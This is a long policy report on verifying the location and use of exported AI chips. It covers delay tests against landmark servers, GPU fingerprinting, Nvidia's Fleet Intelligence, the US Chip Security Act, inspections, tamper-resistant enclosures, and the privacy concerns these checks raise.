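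Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 ms rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive in under 1 ms to rule China out.

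More landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be. For example, two landmarks might be 600 km apart, with the chip answering the first in 4 ms and the second in 5 ms. Assuming the signals travel through fibre, the chip must be within 400 km of the first landmark and 500 km of the second. The circles around the landmarks overlap in an area of about 138,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greece and about a quarter of the smaller circle.

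Delay gives only a maximum distance because a reply can be slowed by things such as indirect cable routes and switches that hold data while they handle other traffic. A chip in the building next to the landmark could take 10 ms to answer, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, since congestion only adds time. Even then, the test can distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from another across the road.

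### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. They cite a 2024 IAPS estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. If the network served a million exported chips, the higher figure would be $12.50 per chip per year, which is trivial for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Investigating the chips that failed the test would cost extra.

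Nvidia introduced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as optional software for managing data centres, and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses this data and communication delays to judge whether chips are in an authorised place.

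The software works on Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips, but it uses signed attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, a dishonest operator could probably falsify the data more easily.

Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to adopt the system and will provide it to them free of charge, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If the actual number is close to that, it is less than 1 per cent of the 16 million chips that Deloitte expects the leading AI chip company to make in 2026 alone.

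Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect or exactly how it would check chip locations during government audits, and TechRadar found no stated penalty for customers who fail to comply. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, which excludes other buyers such as the resellers and front companies through which many smuggled chips appear to pass.

### What the test can miss

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the test therefore reveals little between export and installation, when a smuggler can most easily redirect a shipment. A deadline for bringing every chip online would shorten this gap, although an honest buyer might miss it because of a construction delay.

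A smuggled chip is unlikely to respond to a location check from the wrong country, because its new owner can keep it off the internet. The verifier then learns only that a registered chip has stopped responding, which also happens when a chip breaks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, 4,500 of a million exported chips would be replaced each year, more than half the roughly 8,000 chips in the Super Micro shipments of spring 2025. A smuggler could report diverted chips as broken, so the verifier would need to inspect any chip reported as broken.

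An owner might also try to make a distant chip pass the test by using a private fibre line, which can carry a signal more directly than the ordinary internet. This can work if the verifier bases the time limit on normal internet speeds, but not if the limit is based on the speed of light in a vacuum. The stricter limit requires landmarks close enough for chips in their declared locations to pass, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. An owner can hide a chip's location by delaying its replies, but this can't make the chip look closer. The verifier should therefore treat a chip as unverified if its replies never arrive within the limit.

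The timings are also useless if an adversary controls the landmark, because the adversary can then fake them. Requiring consistent results from several independently run landmarks would make faking them harder.

A more basic weakness is that someone could extract a chip's secret key. Another device could then use the key to answer from the authorised site while the real chip works elsewhere. ASF and GeoComply describe the key as "unextractable", but Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. A chip's owner always has physical access, so a verifier should not assume that the key cannot be extracted.

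### Recognising a GPU by its physical fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small physical differences from manufacturing. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units add one to a shared counter at the same time, and each unit records the value it finds. The order in which the units reach the counter differs slightly between GPUs, even of the same model, so the list of values can serve as a fingerprint.

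If a chip had only one fingerprint, the owner could record it, move the chip and send the recording from the old site. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which determines which parts of each unit join the race and when. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the program with many seeds before selling the chip and store the results. Later, a landmark server would send one of those seeds, compare the answer with the stored result and measure the delay as before.

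Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run matched correctly 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). When they used the better match of two runs, every result was correct (95 per cent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 per cent). In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

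These results show that the GPUs differ measurably, but several questions remain before anyone could use the method for verification:

- **Scale:** A fleet of a million chips may contain pairs that are much more alike than any two in a sample of 24.
- **Stability:** The fingerprint might change as a chip ages, or after transport, a restart or a change in temperature.
- **Forgery:** An attacker might learn to simulate a chip's answers or run the program faster than expected. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones would still face others.

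Timing may be the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the network delays that the test has to measure. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 ms, the uncertainty in distance would be about 2,900 km in fibre, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent, but their accuracy figures do not account for variation in it.

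Recording the fingerprints would also take time at the factory. Using a new seed every day for five years would require 1,825 seeds. With eight runs for each, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would need almost 12 hours per chip. Weekly tests would reduce this to less than two hours.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would legally require checks on exported chips. According to FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, its lead sponsors are Representatives Bill Huizenga (Republican) and Bill Foster (Democrat), and Senator Tom Cotton (Republican) sponsors the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill in March 2026.

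The fullest recent text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which he offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would require the Commerce Department to ensure that data-centre AI chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a country of concern. Despite its name, this need not be a function of the chip. Four kinds of mechanism would count:

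- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, with conditions on secure control of the chips;
- delay tests using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- other methods that Commerce judges able to show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

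Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first requirements might not apply until the end of 2027. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

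#### Changes since 2025

The original bill was stricter. The definition in the 2025 text published by the House China Select Committee had no list of options, and the bill required location verification. A draft of July 2025 published by the House Rules Committee already allowed audits and company statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the deadlines in the original with those in the version the committee approved in March 2026. The June amendment loosened the reporting duty further:

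| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Several, including audits | Several, including audits |
| Reports of possible diversion or tampering | Required, within 180 days | Required, within one year | Commerce may require them |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
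| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce judges appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

A failed location check is useful only if someone reports it. The March text would have required companies to tell BIS, the export-control bureau, whenever a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to include this reporting duty in its rules.

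On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put the Act into the defence bill. The bill would also include the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. People familiar with the talks told her that the three acts had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the final wording could differ from the June text.

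#### Arguments for and against

The sponsors want to make export controls harder to evade. They also argue that better evidence could make the controls less restrictive. In the 2025 text, they expected it to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June version, Commerce would be asked to recommend such changes. Honest buyers would benefit only if the government relaxed the controls in return.

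In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an *MIT Technology Review* interview, reports that Foster recalled Nvidia representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

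Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for connected chips whose operators cooperate. "Untested" is fairer, because there appears to be no public trial of the delay test on a large fleet whose owners were trying to defeat it.

According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that the supply chain was too complicated to track. He blamed buyers further down the chain, "from our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. A long chain of resellers makes sales records unreliable, which strengthens the case for checking the chip itself, because a delay test does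 not depend on knowing who resold it.

Security specialists worry that the mechanism could add vulnerabilities to the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to read messages. A researcher found a major flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and it was never widely used. The comparison is imperfect, because a chip can sign a random number without giving anyone access to its data. Still, any new firmware that communicates with an outside server may contain flaws. The paper also argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale.

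Supporters answer that the bill rules out the most feared functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text is weaker. Under it, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, and another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

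Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. It accepts "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so a company that knew the date could move equipment before the inspectors arrived. A central record of exported chips and their users is also optional under the bill, although it could later help to verify a treaty. Both criticisms are well founded. Without a complete list of chips, no one could tell which ones were missing, even with an accurate delay test.

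The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for ten more employees at BIS, and would directly cost companies less than $214 million a year. The second figure covers only the cost of answering requests for information, and only for companies that do not need a licence. It excludes the cost of putting mechanisms into most restricted chips, because federal rules on such estimates do not count conditions attached to export licences.

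### Inspections, cameras and return requests

Because the Act accepts several methods, Commerce would have to decide when a delay test was enough. Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking a chip's location that governments or companies could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and hidden ownership |
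| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High cost and staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Synthetic video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped labels and replicas |
| Delay test | High | Not invasive | Chips in storage or transit, copied keys |

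The "high" rating for the delay test is partly a forecast, because the method has little track record. The test's main advantage is that it can check thousands of chips every day without anyone visiting them.

On-site inspectors can examine chips in storage and test whether the equipment works, but they need to know who they are dealing with. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that companies name their representatives in advance and that inspectors check those representatives' credentials on arrival. Inspectors also need access. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation, after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. A supplier can reasonably stop selling to a company that refuses an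 inspection, even though a refusal does not prove smuggling.

Checking chips by video costs less than sending inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage, each within view of another camera. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee could carry one through the building while an auditor gave unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code. AI-generated video makes both methods less trustworthy than they would have been a few years ago, and better video models could weaken them further.

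Under a random return request, the owner has to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff check the chips and send them back. If an owner had diverted 500 of its 10,000 chips, a request for 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it had diverted only 100, the chance would be 39 per cent.

The deadline gives some protection, but a smuggler could fly a chip from southern China to Singapore in about four hours. The smuggler would first have to remove the chip from a working cluster and get it across the border unnoticed, which might be manageable for one chip but much harder for dozens. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for honest owners, who already swap out faulty chips and could borrow replacements from a government stock. Their evidence comes from A100 and H100 servers, but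 the disruption may be greater in Blackwell racks, where 72 GPUs work together. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

They recommend combining the methods. Delay tests would run continuously, a failed test would lead to a video check, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites and unexplained cases. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but its weakness is that it concentrates on declared chips at known sites. The same weakness contributed to the International Atomic Energy Agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the agency still relied on inspecting declared facilities. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, that could include factory output,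 electricity use and intelligence about smuggling networks.

### What a chip's location proves

An outsider who verifies a chip's location learns very little about whether anyone is developing AI responsibly, because the location doesn't show who is using the chip or what they are using it for.

Location is more useful when combined with other evidence. It helps establish which country's laws apply and where inspectors should go. If a verifier could locate every chip on a complete register, it could also estimate the maximum computing power available in each region and notice when a large number of chips disappeared. To determine whether the chips had trained a model above an agreed limit, the verifier would still need usage meters or cluster checks.

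The Chip Security Act would provide only part of this evidence, because it excludes chips inside the United States. It would not require American developers to show where their chips at home are, however large the models they train on them. Avellar and Grunewald still see export controls as a chance to test methods that a later international agreement could use. That agreement would also have to cover American data centres, and the other parties would need to trust the landmarks and the chips' keys.

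## Protecting the mechanisms from the chip's owner

Signed counts, cluster limits, licences and location checks all depend on secret keys and circuits that the chip's owner must not be able to extract or alter, even though the owner has the chip, often for years. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security usually protects users' data and manufacturers' designs from outsiders, but when a chip is used to monitor its user, the attacker may be that user.

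The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an example of the usual approach. It calls for chips that protect a developer's models even if someone physically attacks the hardware, and for controlled entrances, shielded rooms and shielded racks around those chips. The developer wants all of these defences to work. In verification, the same developer would run the building and employ the guards, so the verifier could rely only on defences inside the hardware or ones it could check itself.

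An owner also has more time than a thief and can buy spare chips to practise on. A state may have the kind of laboratory that chipmakers use to find manufacturing faults, and O'Gara and colleagues note that some tools for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper. Chips are also becoming more complex, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular security circuit but also harder for a verifier to spot a malicious circuit hidden in the design.

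### Four terms and a standard

O'Gara and colleagues define four terms that people often use loosely:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has tampered with the device | A seal that tears when someone lifts the lid |
| Tamper-resistant | Tampering costs more than some attackers can afford, but not all | Components set in a material that is hard to work with |
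| Tamper-respondent | The device reacts when it detects tampering | A case that erases the secret key when someone opens it |
| Tamper-proof | No relevant attacker has the ability and money to succeed | A case that no company could open, if companies are the only concern |

Whether a device is tamper-proof therefore depends on the adversary. For example, a case that is tamper-proof against a company may be only tamper-resistant against a state.

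The closest thing to an independent test is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counted four devices with the highest rating, level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Their makers publish little about the defences, because secrecy is part of the protection. That secrecy would be a problem in an agreement between rival states, since each would want to examine the design before trusting it.

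The certified devices are specialised processors that give off far less heat and need fewer connections than an AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the standard to cover high-performance hardware and side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through, for example, power use. A certificate would still show only that a product had passed certain tests, not how long it could withstand a state that spent years attacking a single design.

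### What commercial TEEs are meant to withstand

In 2025 researchers used physical access to machines to defeat trusted execution environments (TEEs) from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that Nvidia had not claimed its product would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

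*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that TEEs on AI chips need more research before governments could rely on them to verify workloads. It cites SGX, Intel's earlier TEE for ordinary processors, in which researchers repeatedly found serious weaknesses. Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses with new firmware, but an update can't add a physical barrier to a chip already in a data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a workshop on verifying AI development, therefore calls for enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them.

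### Detecting an intrusion

An enclosure is a sealed case around a chip, a server or a rack. In one common design, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. Cutting or drilling the wall changes the reading, and the device can respond within milliseconds. AI chips make this harder because their heat can shift the readings. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that cooling and fast links have to pass through the enclosure, and each opening is a possible way in.

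Radio monitoring covers the space inside the case as well as its walls. A transmitter sends radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect and spread. Opening the case or inserting a tool changes the pattern. This could suit an air-cooled server, whose case can't be completely closed. However, Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested their prototype only with metal probes. Fans and temperature changes would probably also affect the pattern, so the system would have to distinguish their effects from those of an intrusion.

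Both methods need power, and an owner can unplug a server. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the enclosure that keeps the sensors working during shipping, storage and restarts. If the battery runs low, the device has to respond as it would to an attack, because otherwise an attacker could wait for it to run out. An honest buyer could then lose the use of chips that had spent too long in a warehouse. A larger battery outside the enclosure could make this less likely by supplying most of the power. Removing it would start a delay long enough for maintenance, after which the smaller battery inside would trigger the response.

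#### Keys derived from the enclosure

Another method protects the device even when it has no power. Accidental manufacturing variations make the walls of every enclosure slightly different. Each time the device starts, a circuit measures these variations and uses them to calculate a secret key, which decrypts information the device needs. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements change, the circuit calculates the wrong key, and the information stays unreadable. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function (PUF). A key based on the chip's own silicon identifies the chip but does not protect the enclosure around it.

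Calculating the key can take several seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose that the same circuit switch to active monitoring once it has the key, and delete the key if it detects an intrusion. The measurements would also have to produce the same key whether the enclosure is hot or cold.

This method is better at protecting secrets than at stopping someone from using the chip. To stop a chip from working after an attack, the designer has to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every chip, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

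### Erasing keys and disabling chips

The simplest response to an intrusion is to erase the chip's secret keys (zeroisation). The chip can then no longer sign reports, and the attacker can't use its keys to forge them. But the chip may still be able to compute, so the verifier has to notice that its reports have stopped. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any chip that misses one.

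Erasing the reporting key is not enough when the hardware is supposed to enforce a licence or a cluster limit. The chip then has to stop working before the attacker can disable the mechanism. It could erase a key that it needs to start up, as some commercial security modules already do, or it could damage itself permanently:

- Antifuses are tiny switches that a high voltage closes permanently. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip, so that repairing them all would be very difficult. This has to be part of the chip's original design.
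- Capacitors could store enough charge to destroy vital circuits. Manufacturers could add them without redesigning the main chip.
- A thin layer of reactive material could destroy the chip with heat. This would leave no doubt that the chip no longer worked, but it could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard.

An attacker might also keep the protected parts intact and rebuild the equipment around them, as Chinese factories reportedly did with gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing components so that each checks the others' identity and won't work in a new combination. Pairing matters most for designs with a separate security processor, because someone could otherwise intercept the AI chips before the manufacturer fitted that processor.

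### Cooling and repair

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, all of that heat has to pass through the wall. The temperature difference across the wall is

ΔT = P × L ÷ (k × A)

where P is the power, L is the thickness of the wall, k is the thermal conductivity of the material and A is the area of the die. Petrie and colleagues considered a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres behind 2 centimetres of copper, which has a conductivity of 401 watts per metre per degree:

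ΔT = 700 × 0.02 ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43 °C

If the cooler kept the outer surface at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, which is acceptable. The B200 spreads its heat over two dies, and if each had the same area as the die in this example, the temperature difference across the metal would be about 36 °C. So heat alone does not rule out a thick metal wall, but the calculation leaves out the thermal resistance at each joint between materials. Two centimetres of copper would also take up a lot of space in racks meant to hold as many chips as possible.

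The enclosure could instead contain the cooling system. A sealed loop of liquid inside it could pass heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the boundary. In air-cooled servers, air could flow through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and the radio system could check whether anyone had changed the foam's shape.

Repairs are easiest with one chip per enclosure, because staff can replace the whole unit. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop, since they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but staff would need to open them more often. Meta's training run had one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about every 29 days, or 38 in three years. Some of these would need only a restart. Manufacturers could include spare chips, which is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in Google's TPU networks,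 where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data between the others. A large enclosure is also more rewarding to attack, because opening it gives access to every chip inside.

### False alarms

A tamper sensor on a single chip might seem very reliable if it gave only one false alarm in ten years. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, this would produce

100,000 ÷ (10 × 365) ≈ 27 false alarms a day,

or one every 53 minutes. At Meta's failure rate, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also uses, this cluster would already have about 48 hardware failures a day. The tamper sensors would therefore raise the number of interruptions by more than half.

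The owner's loss depends on what each false alarm triggers. If the chip only pauses until someone checks it, the owner loses some working time and needs staff who are always available. If the chip destroys itself, the owner loses 10,000 chips a year, worth about $250 million at $25,000 each. For the cluster to have only one false alarm a month, each chip would have to average one about every 8,300 years. Manufacturers can't test a sensor for that long, so they would have to estimate the rate from large samples and accelerated tests.

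Extra sensors can cause more false alarms. Petrie and colleagues suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. If a chip had ten such sensors, and each averaged one false alarm every 100 years, the chip would average one every ten years. Requiring two sensors to trigger together would prevent most false alarms, but the chip might then miss a careful attack that disturbed only one.

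A cooling failure, an earthquake or a faulty batch of batteries could trigger false alarms from thousands of chip sensors within minutes. An outsider might try to trigger them to sabotage a data centre, so Petrie and colleagues list protection against large-scale triggering as a design requirement. Frequent false alarms would also help a dishonest owner, who could blame them for chips it had ruined while practising an attack.

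### The cost of an attack

Petrie and colleagues would ideally make the mechanism technically impossible to bypass. Their easier goal is to make bypassing it too expensive per chip to be worthwhile. The total cost of an attack is roughly F + n × c, where F is the cost of developing the method, n is the number of chips and c is the cost of applying the method to each one.

If all chips share a weakness, such as a firmware flaw, c may be close to zero once someone has found it. If the attacker has to open each enclosure separately, c could be large. The table assumes that either method costs $50 million to develop. The figures are only illustrative, because *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says the real cost per chip is hard to estimate.

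| | Shared weakness | Separate attack on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip after development | $100 | $20,000 |
| Total for 20 chips | $50 million | $50.4 million |
| Total for 32,000 chips | $53 million | $690 million |

Falsifying the meters on all 32,000 chips in the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $690 million if each chip needed a separate attack, almost as much as the $800 million price of the chips. Most companies would find that pointless, though a government that expected a military advantage might not. The first row of totals matters for cluster limits, because an owner might evade them by compromising only about 20 chips, and a high cost per chip would hardly deter that.

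Failed attempts add to the cost of an attack if they cause the enclosure to destroy the chip. If one attempt in five failed, an attacker who wanted 32,000 working chips would need to start with 40,000 and would lose 8,000, worth $200 million. To finish within a year, the attacker would also need enough laboratories and staff to open 110 enclosures a day, which would be hard to keep secret.

The attacker will compare the cost of opening protected chips with the cost of other ways to get computing power. If smuggling in chips without the mechanism costs less, stronger enclosures will achieve little.

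#### Inspections, varied designs and replacement

Random inspections are most effective against large-scale tampering. If an owner had altered 32,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspecting ten at random would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it had altered only 20, inspecting 1,000 would have an 18 per cent chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine.

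O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that one successful attack opens only some of the chips. If there were four equally common designs with no shared weakness, an attacker would have to develop four separate attacks to open all the chips. But the verifier would also have to examine four designs, and there is little variety at present because Nvidia dominates the market.

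Replacing old chips also limits how long an attack remains useful. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years or that a new generation arrives every two. An attack that took two years to develop would then work for only a year before the owner retired the chips. This assumes that each new generation fixes the known weaknesses and that owners retire their old chips. But an owner that wanted to break a limit would have a good reason to keep the vulnerable ones.

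### How strong the protection has to be

Existing security features may be enough against an adversary that spends little and fears discovery. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes TEEs as potentially adequate for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. A covert adversary will spend more, so the verifier would also need tamper-evident enclosures and regular inspections. Attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed would be much harder.

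Seals are not enough against an adversary who tampers openly, so the hardware has to disable itself or be too expensive to open in large numbers. Nobody appears to have publicly shown that an enclosure for AI chips can do this. O'Gara and colleagues say existing anti-tamper techniques still need extensive testing on AI chips, and recommend combining several that can trigger one another so that an attacker can't study each one separately.

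Supporters think this is a solvable engineering problem. IFP argues for a tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor for checking claims, because there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring that is not secured in hardware. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". They were less sure that it could be secure enough without making chips much more expensive or slower, and did not know whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which develops the same design, judged that states probably could defeat them.

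Other researchers try not to depend on the enclosure. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round verification based on chips or attached devices until research progresses substantially, and they list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. In the working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya requires guards, access controls and inspections around the equipment, rather than relying on seals, PUFs or signing keys alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a regime in which inspectors initially have continuing access to the chips, and operators switch off any hardware that can't be verified.

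These proposals move much of the protection from the chip to the building. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* similarly suggests combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access. This is more realistic than expecting a chip to resist tampering indefinitely in a state's laboratory, but it works only while the state lets the verifier in. The sceptics currently have the stronger case when the owner is openly hostile, because nobody has yet built and tested the product that supporters describe.

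Tests by skilled attackers would provide better evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds a verification system and another tries to break it. The company cites an assessment that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field. Even if the system withstood the attacks, the result would apply only to attackers with similar skills and resources, and a state could spend far more.

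## Privacy, backdoors and distrust between states

An enclosure that keeps the owner out of a chip also stops the owner from checking what is inside. A Chinese company that bought an American chip with a sealed security processor would have to trust that the processor did only what the seller claimed. The mechanism therefore needs safeguards for the owner as well as for the verifier.

### What a mechanism could reveal or allow

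Even a count of operations can reveal a trade secret. A rival who saw daily counts from a developer's cluster could tell when a large training run began, how big it was and whether it had stalled. O'Gara and colleagues note that data passed to a government agency might also leak. They warn that leaks could speed up a race between developers by letting a company copy a competitor's breakthrough. Even the fear of leaks might make a company hurry to stay ahead.

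Military computing makes this problem harder. O'Gara and colleagues presume that the mechanisms would also have to cover government and military chips, although information about these is especially sensitive and spies already target computing hardware. A state that exempted its military data centres could train a forbidden model in them, but including them would create a new channel through which information could leave its most secret buildings.

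A monitoring agency could also learn a lot about companies and the public, and might gain control over which AI projects go ahead. O'Gara and colleagues are unsure how much this would add to the power of authoritarian governments, which already use facial recognition and internet censorship. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues point out that a government could get similar results by selling chips only to licensed cloud companies and ordering them to watch their customers. This is a fair point about a government's power at home, but a mechanism inside the chip could extend that power to data centres abroad, where the government can't give orders to the cloud company.

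A regulator could abuse a mechanism that can stop chips from working, or a criminal could steal its keys, as with an offline licence. Concentrating this power in one agency makes that agency a more attractive target.

### The Clipper chip

Critics of chip-based checks often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials listen in. The government introduced it in 1993 and argued it would help stop terrorists. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow. During a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with its own secret key. Officials with legal authority could obtain both halves of the secret key, recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation.

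In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the Clipper chip's government access. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to check the block of data that let officials decrypt a call, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one worked, then make encrypted calls that officials could not decrypt. O'Gara and colleagues attribute the chip's failure to privacy concerns and technical weaknesses. Few people had reason to buy it when they could use encryption without a government key.

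AI chips differ most from the Clipper chip in what they would reveal. A signed random number or operation count contains no private messages, and nobody else needs a copy of the chip's secret key. But the NSA also kept Clipper's encryption method secret, so buyers had to trust a design they could not examine, and the same would be true of a proprietary security processor. Blaze's attack on Clipper helped users escape monitoring, and a verifier of AI chips would have to prevent that kind of evasion.

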